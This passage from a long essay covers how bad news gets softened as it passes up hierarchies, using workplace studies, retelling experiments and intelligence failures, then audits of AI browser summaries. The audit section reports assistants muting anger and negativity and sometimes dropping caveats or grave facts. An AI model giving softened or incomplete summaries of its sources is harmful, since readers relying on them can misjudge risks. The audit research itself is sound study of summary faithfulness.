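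In 1986, Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani looked for more of the causes by surveying over 300 clerical and managerial employees of a large public utility, from 16 job classifications and eight ranks. The employees described their supervisors, the stress of their roles and how they themselves distorted messages. The Decision Lab lists four kinds of distortion that Fulk and Mani distinguished: passing on only some of the information received ("gatekeeping"), summarising with uneven emphasis, withholding useful information, and actively changing it.

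Employees who trusted their supervisor and found them supportive reported less distortion, particularly less gatekeeping. Those who were unsure what their role required reported more distortion. Fear isn't needed to explain the second result. An engineer who doesn't know whether reporting a cracked beam is her job or the inspector's may say nothing, while the inspector assumes she has reported it. Bella's imagined technologist and midlevel manager behaved in much the same way.

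The same people rated both their supervisor and their own honesty, which weakens the design. An employee who resents a supervisor may describe the supervisor as untrustworthy and feel freer to admit keeping things from them. Fulk and Mani promised anonymity, which helps with candour but doesn't solve this problem.

Researchers now call subordinates' reluctance to share bad news with their supervisors the hierarchical MUM effect. In *Can we talk?*, Scrimpshire, Lensges and colleagues (2021) define it to include both deliberately withholding information and leaving out the worst details. They surveyed employees of a large healthcare organisation over three weeks. Employees who had a good working relationship with their supervisor tended to feel more empowered, and those who felt empowered withheld less. The association between empowerment and withholding less was stronger where bottom-line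 mentality, a narrow concern with results, was low. The survey can't show that empowerment made employees more candid, since supervisors may give more freedom to subordinates who already tell them things.

The studies agree fairly well on the conditions under which people filter more, but they provide little evidence of how often people soften reports. An association between ambition and filtering would look the same whether ambitious people softened one report in three or one in three hundred.

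### What employees keep to themselves

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees, mostly for about half an hour, about times when they had felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them. Thirty-four (85 percent) recalled at least one such time when they thought the issue was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23 percent said they definitely were not.

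The 85 percent figure counts people who had been silent at least once, so it does not measure how often bad news is withheld. Suppose that the interviewees had had one occasion a week to raise a problem during their average of four years in the job. If each had kept quiet on a random 1 percent of those 200 or so occasions, 87 percent would have been silent at least once. The interviews are compatible with people who speak up 99 times out of 100, but also with much more silence. The 23 percent who felt generally uncomfortable suggest that silence is concentrated in certain people. An officer who never passes on bad news does more damage than the same number of silences spread over many officers, because every warning that comes through him is lost.

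The topics people avoided included problems an organisation would want to know about. The most common was the poor performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned. Problems with the organisation's processes or performance were next, at 35 percent, followed by pay, at 27.5 percent. An employee of a non-profit organisation told the interviewers that he and his colleagues usually didn't tell the project directors about gaps in the research.

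| Reason for staying silent | Share who gave it | People out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Own inexperience, short tenure or low rank | 32.5% | 13 |
| Being labelled, for instance as a troublemaker | 30% | 12 |
| An organisation closed to upward communication | 30% | 12 |
| Damage to a relationship | 27.5% | 11 |
| Speaking up would change nothing | 25% | 10 |
| Retaliation or punishment | 22.5% | 9 |
| Harm to someone else | 20% | 8 |
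| An unsupportive supervisor | 20% | 8 |

Only a few more interviewees gave the most common reason than the least common, so the order means little. The range of reasons is more informative. Outright punishment was only one of the interviewees' fears, and a quarter of them had stopped expecting a response. A superior who never punishes anyone could still receive filtered reports if she never acts on them. Interviewees also mentioned several motives at once, including concern for others and for themselves, which may be why experiments that look for a single motive keep producing conflicting results.

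Many had learned to keep quiet by watching others. Some had seen colleagues suffer for speaking up, and one knew that the boss had already brushed off somebody who raised the problem. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 had some evidence that co-workers were uncomfortable about the same issue. Where people learn silence this way, a second chain of reports gives less protection than it appears to, because two officers who watched the same captain lose a promotion over a bad report may both leave bad news out of their own.

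Milliken and colleagues found their interviewees in part-time MBA classes at a university in New York and told them in advance what the study was about, so people with a story to tell may have been more likely to volunteer. Nearly a third worked in financial services, and none of the quotations comes from a soldier. The interviewees were recalling times they had kept silent, so the study also can't detect cases in which someone softened a report without noticing.

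### Why bad news survives in retold stories

In a transmission chain, a laboratory version of the children's game of telephone, one participant reads a story and rewrites it for the next, who rewrites it for the one after that. The unpleasant parts of a story tend to last along such a chain, which would be surprising if people simply disliked passing on bad news. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, summarises a 2017 experiment in which Bebbington and colleagues gave people a story with both positive and negative elements. People were more likely to remember and pass on the negative ones. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) review two decades of such research in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, and list the advantage of negative over positive information among its established results. They also note that language models show many of the same biases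 when they summarise the same material.

Acerbi ran 120 chains of three people. Half the chains began with a negative version of a short story and half with a neutral version that differed in one detail. The first participant read the original and rewrote it as if telling a friend, and the next two worked only from the previous rewrite. Coders recorded which pieces of information from the original survived at each step. Every chain lost information, but those with the negative version kept more. The experiment had no positive version, so it shows an advantage for negative news only over neutral news. Some earlier studies have found that both positive and negative emotional content spreads well.

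A good memory for bad news can't explain why subordinates leave it out, so the cause must come later, when they decide what to say. Chain experiments usually skip that decision, because participants must retell what they have read. Acerbi's second experiment asked 1,200 other people only whether they would share the same stories. The odds of sharing the negative version were about 1.9 times those of the neutral one when people imagined posting anonymously, and about 1.8 times when they imagined posting to friends. People said they would share less often with friends (322 times out of 1,800, against 482 when anonymous), perhaps out of concern for their reputation, but they still favored the negative stories.

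The results were different for stories about threats. They survived retelling better than their neutral versions, but people were not reliably more willing to share them. A warning about a bridge is threat-related information, so people may remember it well without being especially inclined to pass it on. Acerbi also cites an earlier study by van Leeuwen and colleagues that found only limited support for a preference for negative stories when people choose what to pass on.

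The teller's status also matters, though apparently less than the content. In *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021) played British and American participants invented creation stories, read in a high-prestige or a low-prestige accent. After a five-minute distraction, the participants retold what they remembered. They recalled more of the stories read in the high-prestige accent, but negative emotional, social and survival-related content had a stronger effect on recall. The experiment involved only one retelling, and it varied the speaker's status, whereas the question in an organisation is usually about the listener's.

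### Who hears the news

Participants in transmission chains have nothing to lose by passing on bad news. An outbreak in a fictional hospital affects people whom neither the teller nor the listener knows. By contrast, Rosen and Tesser's participants were about to tell a man something bad about his own life. People may spread bad news about third parties but withhold it from those it concerns and from those who can punish them, which would reconcile the two bodies of evidence.

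The cleanest test of whether people withhold bad news from the person it concerns is a 1972 experiment by Tesser, Rosen and Conlee. Each participant sat in a waiting room with two people who worked for the experimenters. Both left, and after a message arrived with good or bad news for one of them, either that person or the other, a third party, came back. Most participants told the third party whether the news was good or bad, but only half passed on bad news to the person it concerned. The message and the setting stayed the same, so the difference must come from who came back. Everyone passed on good news to the person it concerned, so participants weren't simply reluctant to talk to that person.

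Bad news can spread among coworkers, as it does in retold stories, without reaching the boss. In several cases in Milliken's interviews, employees said that a problem was common knowledge among their peers but that nobody had told senior management. These are the employees' accounts, and a manager might remember hearing about the problem.

In the same interviews, a colleague's poor performance belonged to the category of news that employees most often kept from people above them. This contradicts the simple version of the rule, by which they should readily tell the boss bad news about a third party. One woman knew that the underperformer was the boss's favourite, and another person didn't want to be seen as snitching. Evidently, the recipient's power, or loyalty to the person whom the news is about, can silence people even when the news doesn't directly concern the recipient.

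| Who receives the news | Can't punish the messenger | Can punish the messenger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone it doesn't concern | Passed on freely: 1972 waiting room; Acerbi's sharing experiment | Often withheld: complaints about colleagues in Milliken and colleagues |
| Someone it concerns | Often withheld: Glenn Lester; lost postcards | Often withheld: problems with the organisation's processes in Milliken and colleagues |

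On this evidence, either condition is enough to hold bad news back. But the left-hand column comes from experiments and the right-hand column from recollections, so we can't tell from the table whether the two effects add up. *A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* comes closer to measuring power directly. Its 275 university students read scenarios with good or bad news in which the messenger depended on the recipient either a great deal or very little. The students were more willing to pass on good news than bad, and this difference varied with how much the messenger depended on the recipient. The study tested whether people use good news to ingratiate themselves, which would give them a reason to tell powerful people good news even if they weren't afraid to tell them bad news.

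For a commander, the two conditions usually coincide. She has no personal tie to the bridge, but the convoy plan is hers and she writes her captains' evaluations. Lower down, they may not coincide. The patrol leader didn't choose the route, and a washed-out pier makes a good story to tell other engineers. If the reconciliation is right, the warning should pass easily among people who have no stake in the plan and weaken at the first officer who has to give someone unwelcome news about their own decision. Layers would then differ greatly in how much they soften the warning, so the number of layers would be a poor predictor of the loss. Cheap-talk models imply something similar, because in them the most biased officer limits what gets through.

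### From one sender to a chain of command

The human evidence is weakest on the effect of several layers. The MUM experiments follow one messenger and one recipient. Transmission-chain experiments use several messengers, but none outranks another. The utility Fulk and Mani studied had eight ranks, but each employee described only dealings with their own supervisor, and nobody followed a report from the bottom to the top.

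Any estimate of how much bad news survives several layers depends almost entirely on the rate chosen for each layer, because the rates these studies allow differ so much. If every layer passed on bad news only 26 percent of the time, as the people who met Glenn Lester did, fewer than one warning in 200 would survive four layers. No organisation could run like that for long, and Lester's messengers had no duty to tell him and no consequences to fear from keeping quiet. A loss of 1 percent at each layer would be enough to produce Milliken's result. At that rate, 96 percent of warnings would survive four layers, and 83 percent would survive the nineteen that Light counted in US veterans' hospitals.

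The samples don't narrow this range much. Many of the experiments used students, often in imagined situations. The surveys asked people to report their own evasions, which the least candid have the most reason to understate. Much of the work on subordinates and supervisors also dates from before 1990, when superiors had fewer ways to check a report against the underlying records. An officer whose commander can open the patrol's photographs herself may be more careful about writing "light vehicles only", or may expect her to be too busy to look.

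## Case reports of failures blamed on filtered reporting

After a disaster, investigators sometimes trace a report from the bottom of an organisation to the top by questioning witnesses and comparing drafts. They can find the rank at which the report changed, and sometimes the words that changed. No survey has followed a report all the way up. People who blame failures on filtered reporting often cite five cases: the Soviet Union before the German invasion of 1941, the space shuttle Challenger, Saddam Hussein's Iraq, the US campaign against Islamic State, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

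In *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), the sociologist Harold Wilensky gave a general explanation for such cases. He traced failures of "intelligence", meaning all the information a business or government needs for its decisions, to hierarchy, specialisation and centralisation. In a hierarchy, subordinates have an obvious motive to make the information they give superiors look good, because superiors can also use it to judge them. Specialisation scatters facts among units that guard them from one another, and centralisation leaves decisions to a few people far from the events. Wilensky didn't think reform could remove the problem, because a large organisation needs all three.

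If filtered reporting explains a failure, investigators should find that the news was accurate at lower levels but wrong at the top, and that someone in between knew the accurate version. But leaders can also be misinformed because the people below them made an honest mistake, and they can ignore accurate information.

### Warnings of the German attack in 1941

Stalin received a great deal of accurate bad news before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. A CIA review of David Murphy's book *What Stalin Knew* cites one count of 87 separate, credible warnings in 1940 and 1941. Some reached him with a label that made them easy to dismiss.

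In July 1940 Stalin removed Ivan Proskurov, the head of military intelligence, and Filipp Golikov took over. According to HistoryNet, which also reviews Murphy's book, Golikov dismissed warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation. Officials withheld some intelligence from Stalin and altered other reports to fit his conviction that Hitler would not turn east until he had defeated Britain. Golikov's best-known summary, dated 20 March 1941, listed several German plans that agents had reported. One had three army groups advancing on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev, which is close to what happened. Golikov nevertheless concluded that Germany would attack only after beating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was probably disinformation. He was one step below Stalin, and he softened the agents' reports by passing them on while casting doubt on them.

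The state security service had its own agents and its own route to Stalin. Its foreign intelligence chief, Pavel Fitin, recalls in a memoir, published by the Espionage History Archive as *Soviet Intelligence in World War II* (2015), that an urgent message from Berlin on 16 June gave 22 June as the date of the attack. His service immediately reported it to the highest level, and Stalin summoned him and his minister for the next day. Fitin wrote after the date had proved right, so hindsight may have shaped his account. But Stalin's handwritten note on the security service's report survives. The warning had reached him unsoftened, and he wrote, with an obscenity, that its source was spreading disinformation.

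The diplomats' reports show both problems within a single day. According to an article on Weapons and Warfare, a weak source because it is unsigned, the ambassador in London wrote on 21 June that he still thought an attack unlikely, although the British had told him about German troop concentrations. The ambassador in Berlin knew the Kremlin's view and the danger of contradicting it, but finally reported that an invasion was imminent. Stalin apparently concluded that someone had fed him disinformation.

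Stalin may also have had honest reasons to doubt the warnings. In the interview *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, Kirill Anderson points out that the Soviet leadership knew Germany was preparing for war and was preparing too, but did not know when it would start. The warnings gave different dates, and the intelligence agencies sometimes contradicted one another. Each date that passed without an attack would have made the next one less believable. Murphy himself acknowledges that German deception reinforced Stalin's belief and that Soviet intelligence stations in Eastern Europe passed on false reports.

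### The Challenger estimates

The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates within NASA of the chance of such a loss ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

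Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss by then was 22 percent by the engineers' estimate and about 1 in 4,000 by the managers'. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

For softening to produce a thousandfold gap, each of NASA's four levels of flight review would have had to divide the risk by more than five on average. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), Feynman describes finding much the same gap between people in one room. He asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would end a flight. The engineers wrote figures of about 1 in 200 or 1 in 300, and the manager, when pressed, gave 1 in 100,000. It seems unlikely that the engineers' number had shrunk on its way up, because the manager had used a different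 method.

Feynman considered two explanations. NASA's managers may have wanted to assure the government of success to keep their funding, or they may have sincerely believed their figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers (quoted on the blog Laboratorium, 2003). He also found that NASA had gradually loosened its standards for certifying a shuttle as ready to fly, treating each flight that survived a known fault as a reason to accept the fault again.

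The warning about the cold fits the usual pattern of filtering more closely. On the evening before the launch, with temperatures forecast to be far below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, recommended against flying below that temperature because the rubber seals in the rocket joints might fail. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The commission found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition.

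The engineers knew of the danger, Thiokol's managers reversed their advice, and Marshall's managers did not tell their superiors about the dispute. Both groups of managers had heard the bad news in full. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that they did not knowingly gamble, and that engineers and managers had together come to regard damage to the seals as normal over several years of successful flights. On her account, the Marshall managers thought they had settled a technical disagreement at the proper level, and such disagreements did not normally go further up.

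### Fear in Baghdad, and a similar claim about Moscow

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Joint Forces Command had a team reconstruct the war from the Iraqi side. The results appeared in the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006). According to *Report Provides Iraqi Leaders' Perspective of War*, from the US military's media service DVIDS, the team conducted more than 100 interviews, 23 of them with senior members of the regime, and reviewed thousands of captured documents and transcripts of the regime's secret recordings.

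In the project's account, General Raad Hamdani told Saddam and the military leadership on 23 December 1995 that Iraq could not win a conventional war against the United States and should turn its heavy forces into light infantry for guerrilla fighting. Saddam was furious and accused him of thinking like an American. According to Hamdani, the other presenters had meant to say something similar but changed their reports out of fear. About two days later, the air force was due to tell Saddam that a lack of parts and training would finish it by the end of 1996. The meeting led its officers to rewrite the study to say that the air force's capability would increase.

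People further down did the same. An air defence general recalled that everyone lied to the next person up, from first lieutenants to the men who briefed Saddam. Units always reported their morale, training and equipment as "good" or "very good". In December 2002, with an American invasion months away, several Republican Guard commanders decided to tell Saddam the true state of their forces. Before the meeting, his personal secretary told them they had to make Saddam happy, and they lied. Saddam's son Qusay stopped another warning. When the commander of the Guard's II Corps told him the plan to defend Baghdad wouldn't work, Qusay replied that his father had approved it and the commander now had to make it work.

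That commander was also Hamdani. Some of the best evidence comes from men who had a reason to tell the story this way. They had lost a war, and some, such as the former foreign minister Tariq Aziz, were in American custody. A general who says the dictator refused to listen explains the defeat without blaming himself. The secretary claimed Saddam didn't know how weak his army was, and others accused the secretary of helping to deceive him. Captured recordings are better evidence because they weren't made for an American interviewer.

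Saddam did hear accurate warnings. In September 1990, after Iraq occupied Kuwait, the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, told him that war with the United States was inevitable and that Iraq would lose. Saddam ended the meeting before al-Khazraji had finished and later dismissed him. In October 1994, when Saddam wanted to invade Kuwait again, some division commanders cautiously told him that their forces could not yet fight the Americans. He answered that they were thinking about losses, while he saw war as a spiritual battle. He also forbade his intelligence agencies to analyse American policy, calling that his own speciality. According to an account from the Washington Institute, a think tank, Saddam often misunderstood American and Iranian aims because he acted as his own analyst. The Joint Center for Operational Analysis doubts that accurate reports would have prevented the disaster.

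Some of the false reports in 2003 may have been honest. Party officials in the cities along the Euphrates reported that attacks by Iraqi irregulars were enormously successful. The irregulars were in fact dying by the thousands, but the American division had sealed off the cities and seldom entered them, which could look like a retreat to people inside.

Officials have made a similar claim about Vladimir Putin, with much less public evidence. On 30 March 2022, five weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House communications director, Kate Bedingfield, said the United States had information that Putin felt misled by his military and that his advisers were too afraid to tell him the truth. Unnamed American officials told reporters the same, and Jeremy Fleming, the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency, soon made a similar claim in a speech. Neither government published the intelligence.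 In August 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Russia's security service, the FSB, had led the Kremlin to expect a quick collapse in Kyiv. Its reporters relied on intercepted messages and on Ukrainian and Western officials, many of them unnamed, whose governments had an interest in making Putin's circle look dysfunctional. The most direct public evidence is a televised meeting on 21 February 2022, at which Putin impatiently pressed his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, until Naryshkin gave the expected answer. The meeting shows how Putin treated an official who hesitated in front of him, but not what anyone had reported to him beforehand. Without access to Russian files, outsiders can't tell at which level the reports changed, or whether accurate ones existed.

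### Intelligence on Islamic State at US Central Command

US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, began air strikes against Islamic State in August 2014. In May 2015 an analyst complained that the command's intelligence leaders were imposing a false account in which Iraqi forces were doing well and Islamic State was struggling. Two inquiries into the complaint reached conclusions that seemed to contradict each other.

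The House Joint Task Force on CENTCOM Intelligence Analysis (2016) found that CENTCOM's intelligence products were consistently more optimistic than the views of its own senior analysts. Across four campaigns in Iraq, they were also more optimistic than the rest of the intelligence community's and usually more optimistic than events justified. Three Republican-led committees produced these findings while the Defense Department was still investigating (Los Angeles Times, *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State*, 2016). The evidence was limited. The task force interviewed five CENTCOM analysts, three senior leaders and two other people who knew the process, and spoke to the complainant by telephone. Four more analysts declined interviews, and the Defense Department handed over only some of the products the task force requested.

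For the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017), a team of more than 30 people interviewed 120 witnesses and searched 17 million files. They found no falsification and no intentional or systematic distortion. But they confirmed that editors had changed "flee" to "leave" in one product, and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress" in a description of Iraqi troops. One draft stated that Iraqi forces had lost control of a city, but the final version stated that they had ceded its damaged centre and repositioned troops in nearby neighbourhoods.

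Each of these changes softens the news without being an outright lie. The inspectors didn't count them as distortion because the changes didn't alter the facts or the overall assessment. Some witnesses also thought the editors were replacing emotional language with standard military terms.

To look for a trend, the inspectors randomly sampled 140 of the 1,301 products and compared the first draft with the final version of the 137 for which they had both.

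| What changed between first draft and final version | Made the campaign look better | Made the campaign look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tone about Islamic State | 5 products | 9 products |
| Overall tone about Iraqi forces | 8 products | 6 products |
| Individual edits about Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Individual edits about Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |

Only the individual edits about Islamic State lean clearly towards good news, making the enemy look weaker twice as often as stronger. The inspectors reported that this difference was not statistically significant at their 90 percent confidence level. If the 45 edits were independent coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4 percent of the time. The edits probably weren't independent, since one editor may have made several changes to a document for the same reason, so the true probability is likely higher. But the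 inspectors called a nine-to-five split of products in the opposite direction significant, and coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven about 42 percent of the time. The weighting of their sample may explain the discrepancy. The numbers are compatible with either no lean or a modest one.

The comparison also misses some of the filtering because it begins with an analyst's first draft. The Inspector General concluded that some analysts had censored themselves before that point because they thought their leaders wanted a particular story. One division leader told the inspectors that after getting "lit up by a three-star" often enough, people start to look for less inflammatory wording.

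Analysts in both inquiries said that bad news needed more proof than good news. Dibble's messengers similarly cast doubt on a test only if the score was low. The inspectors found that Major General Steven Grove, the head of intelligence, wanted high confidence and greatly valued the views of operators in Iraq, so his directorate sometimes left out intelligence that the operators hadn't confirmed instead of including it with a caveat. Some of those operators were training and advising the Iraqi forces, so they were being asked to confirm bad news about their own work. No witness gave the House task force an example of operators' reports making an assessment more pessimistic.

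If editors require a second source only for bad news, they can bias a summary without changing the wording of any report. Suppose a second source confirms 40 percent of all true reports in time. The summary will then include all the true good news but only 40 percent of the true bad news.

The commander, General Lloyd Austin, probably knew more than his daily summary contained. When Islamic State attacked the Al Asad air base, the summary gave few details and called the attack unsuccessful, although the attackers had breached the perimeter. The command's leaders had received the details in operational messages within hours. Some of the optimism also came from above the intelligence staff. In 2015 Austin told Congress that Islamic State was in a "defensive crouch", but his intelligence leaders indicated to the task force that this was not their best assessment at the time. Islamic State captured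 the city of Ramadi that May.

The two inquiries disagree less than their verdicts suggest. The task force compared the command's products with those of other agencies and with what happened, while the inspectors mainly compared drafts with final versions and looked for intent. Some outside officials told the inspectors that the command was somewhat more optimistic than their own agencies, though not unreasonably so. Both inquiries cite the same survey of the command's analysts and managers, in which about 40 percent reported an attempt to distort or suppress analysis. They still differ mainly on whether mild optimism that nobody ordered counts as distortion. It does under the definition used for the bridge, provided that the senders knew the situation was worse.

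### Filtered, shaped, mistaken or ignored

| Explanation | What the record should contain | A clear example |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | A sender who knew better passed on a rosier version | The Iraqi air force's rewritten study |
| The leader's known wishes | Reports change after a signal from the leader, in the direction the leader wants | Soviet summaries after Proskurov's removal |
| Honest error | People with no reason to please the leader make the same mistake | British doubts about a German attack in 1941 |
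| Ignored news | An accurate report, and proof that the leader received it | Stalin's note on the security service's report |

In *Fixing the Facts* (2011), the political scientist Joshua Rovner examines how leaders politicise intelligence, or push it to match their policy. They can order changes and appoint pliable people, or they can let their wishes be known. He expects this most when leaders have publicly committed themselves to a policy that others contest. Wilensky's explanation implies that any chief of a hierarchy will receive flattering news, but Rovner's implies that this depends on the chief's situation. The Central Command case fits Rovner's explanation somewhat better, because the command climate worsened after new intelligence leaders arrived in 2014 and later improved, while the command remained a hierarchy throughout.

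Leaders' wishes can also push reports towards bad news. In one of Rovner's cases, American leaders wanted evidence of a threat before the Iraq war, and estimates of Iraq's weapons became more alarming. Downs predicted that reports would drift both towards good news and towards what the superior already believes. In the five cases here, the leader wanted good news, so the two effects can't be told apart. The American estimates suggest that when the two effects conflict, reports can move towards the superior's beliefs.

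Leaders may discourage bad news without meaning to. Austin spoke several times about a "narrative", and some analysts thought he wanted a particular story, though the inspectors don't believe he intended that. On another occasion Grove reprimanded a staff officer in front of a large audience. According to the inspectors, he objected because changed slides had left the command before its leaders had seen them, but some analysts concluded that the officer was punished for giving a positive picture of Islamic State's efforts. Analysts who believed this had as much reason to soften their reports as if it had been true.

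Richard Betts, also a political scientist, argues in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that honest errors make intelligence failures inevitable, because evidence is usually ambiguous before a surprise and true warnings become easy to tell from false ones only afterwards. The count of 87 credible warnings to Stalin is hard to interpret without knowing how many reports pointed the other way. British intelligence had no reason to please Stalin, yet until a few weeks before the invasion it expected Hitler to extract concessions from him rather than attack. But Betts thinks that in the best-known failures, the leaders who used the intelligence made the crucial mistakes more often than the people who produced it.

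To prevent another failure, it matters whether bad news was filtered or ignored. A second channel can get around an official who filters, but Stalin's didn't help because he rejected what came through it. Ignoring bad news can also lead subordinates to filter it. Saddam dismissed Khazraji after his warning in 1990 and humiliated Hamdani in 1995, and by 2002 commanders who had decided to tell him the truth lost their nerve at the last moment. An investigator who looked only at events from 2002 on would find that the generals lied to Saddam but miss that he had taught them to.

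### What failures alone cannot show

Each of these cases is in the literature because something went badly and somebody blamed filtered reports. The cases can therefore help explain how filtering works, but they are almost useless for estimating how often it does harm.

Suppose a government runs 1,000 operations and bases 600 of them on filtered reports, and 5 percent of operations fail with or without filtering. Investigators who look only at the 50 failures will find filtering in 30 of them and may well name it as the main cause, although it made no difference. They could discover their mistake only by examining the 950 successes, where they would find filtering at the same 60 percent rate, in 570 cases. Filtering may matter much more in real failures, but studying only failures can't show whether it does.

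Filtering seems to be common even when no disaster follows. Of the 40 employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed, 34 had kept quiet about a problem at least once. *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, reports that US Army officers described dishonest routine reporting as commonplace. The shuttle had completed 24 missions before Challenger's last flight. If NASA's managers already believed their estimate of the risk during those missions, it was just as wrong then, but no commission examined it at the time.

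The selection of cases can also hide harm, because filtering may cause thousands of small losses that never lead to an inquiry, and organisations that collapse slowly leave fewer records than a televised shuttle explosion. Witnesses to a famous failure may also have an interest in blaming filtered reporting, since it lets leaders say that nobody told them and subordinates say that they tried.

Investigators drew reports at random in only one of the five cases, Central Command. At least one edit changed the tone, in one direction or the other, in 32 of the 137 products they sampled (23 percent). The inspectors recorded how the wording changed but not what any commander decided after reading it, so even this sample does not show how often the edits caused harm.

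## Audits of single AI summaries

Researchers can compare AI summaries with their sources, as the Central Command inspectors compared drafts with final versions, but thousands of times over. They have found that news summaries lose emotion more often than they gain it, and that praise is weakened along with criticism. This is muting, which weakens emotion and judgement whether positive or negative, whereas softening affects only bad news. A muted report can still contain every fact a commander needs. Other audits have found that models make a more serious error by omitting grave events, or the caveats on which a decision depends.

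### What browsers do to the news

The largest of these audits, *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), covers 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets. The built-in assistants of Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (Copilot) and Perplexity Comet each summarized every article, producing 41,331 summaries in February and March 2026. They ran with the browsers' default functions, so the audit describes what ordinary users get.

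A classifier, a small model trained to sort texts into categories, labelled each article and summary as negative or not. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated anger and fear as absent, moderate or strong.

| Emotion | Toned down, if the article expressed it | Added, if the article did not | Toned down, by browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 34.8% | 8.8% | Chrome 37%, Edge 36%, Comet 31% |
| Anger | 56.1% | 2.3% | Edge 73%, Chrome 53%, Comet 42% |
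| Fear | 21.2% | 11.7% | Edge 27%, Chrome 20%, Comet 17% |

The gap between 34.8 and 8.8 percent is better evidence than either figure alone. The classifier agreed with a human reader on 85 percent of a small sample (25 articles and their 75 summaries), so some of the changes it found are probably errors. But the articles were split almost evenly between negative and non-negative, so random errors should produce about as many changes in one direction as in the other. Instead, the share of negative texts fell from 49 percent of the articles to about 36 percent of the summaries. Errors could explain that fall only if the classifier judged summaries differently from articles, for instance by mistaking a summary's detached style for neutrality. The fear ratings are less reliable, since GPT-5.2 matched the human reader only 74 percent of the time.

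The summaries preserved fear much better than anger. Perhaps fear in the news comes more from the events, and anger more from the writer's wording. Crime coverage fits this explanation. Summaries introduced fear for 18 percent of the crime articles that had none and reduced it for 17 percent of those that had some.

Some summaries were more negative than their sources. Xia and colleagues read 159 neutral articles that all three browsers had summarized more negatively, and 70 articles without fear to which all three had added some. Usually the summary had condensed a criticism or threat into a blunt claim and dropped the hedges and mitigating context around it. One MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on whether Americans would receive some promised government cheques, quoting both sides. The summaries began by saying that the cheques were almost certainly not coming. Another article reported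 that a fire was under control and then how it had started, while the summaries began with the outbreak. March and Simon's uncertainty absorption works in the same way, and here it made the news sound worse.

### Praise fades too

If the assistants were shielding readers from bad news, they should tone down criticism more often than praise. Xia and colleagues could check this for politics because GPT-5.2 also rated each text as favourable, neutral or hostile towards each American party.

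| Stance of the article | Articles | Summary was more neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 752 | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 2,136 | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 835 | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 4,203 | 22.6% |

Overall, about 38 percent of the favourable stances and 26 percent of the hostile ones faded. Of the articles that a classifier rated as highly engaging, 78 percent received a less engaging summary. These results suggest general muting. However, the audit measured anger and fear but no positive emotion such as hope or relief, and praise for a party is only a rough substitute for good news.

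A close reading of 20 articles and their 60 summaries suggests why criticism lasts longer than praise. Writers often praised a party through framing, emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary can easily strip out. Criticism tended to concern something the party had done, so it remained in summaries that reported the substance. A patrol's warning about a bridge is more like this criticism, because the bad news is what happened to the pier.

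Older models also weakened praise. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama 3 models and Phi-3-mini summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 broadcast news interviews. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each text was positive, neutral or negative. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7 percent of summaries by three of the models and 21 percent of those by Phi-3-mini. Changes from negative to neutral occurred in 3 to 7 percent. These are shares of all summaries, so positive reviews may have changed more often because there were more of them, as is usual for online reviews.

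In the interviews, 9 to 13 percent of summaries went from negative to neutral, but 7 to 9 percent went from neutral to negative. That gap is much smaller than the browser audit would suggest. The comparison can't show whether newer models mute more, because the two audits used different judges and different kinds of text, and developers have long since replaced all four models.

Asking a model to improve a text instead of shortening it can make the tone more negative. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had older open models, including Phi-3 and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, improve argumentative essays and short texts. A sentiment classifier rated the English texts as more negative after rewriting and the short German ones as much more positive. Strengthening an argument is a different task from writing a staff officer's summary, so this is only a reason not to assume that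 every model makes every text more positive.

### A calmer tone or a missing fact

Suppose the patrol leader is angry and reports: "Somebody should have caught this weeks ago. The bridge is a death trap. The footing of the east pier is gone and two of the four main beams have cracked. It cannot carry vehicles, though people can cross on foot." Here are four possible summaries of her message.

| Summary | Tone | What the commander gets wrong |
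|---|---|---|
| "East pier footing gone, two of four beams cracked. No vehicles. Passable on foot." | Calmer | Nothing |
| "Shocking, inexcusable damage to the bridge." | As angry as before | She may think lorries can still cross |
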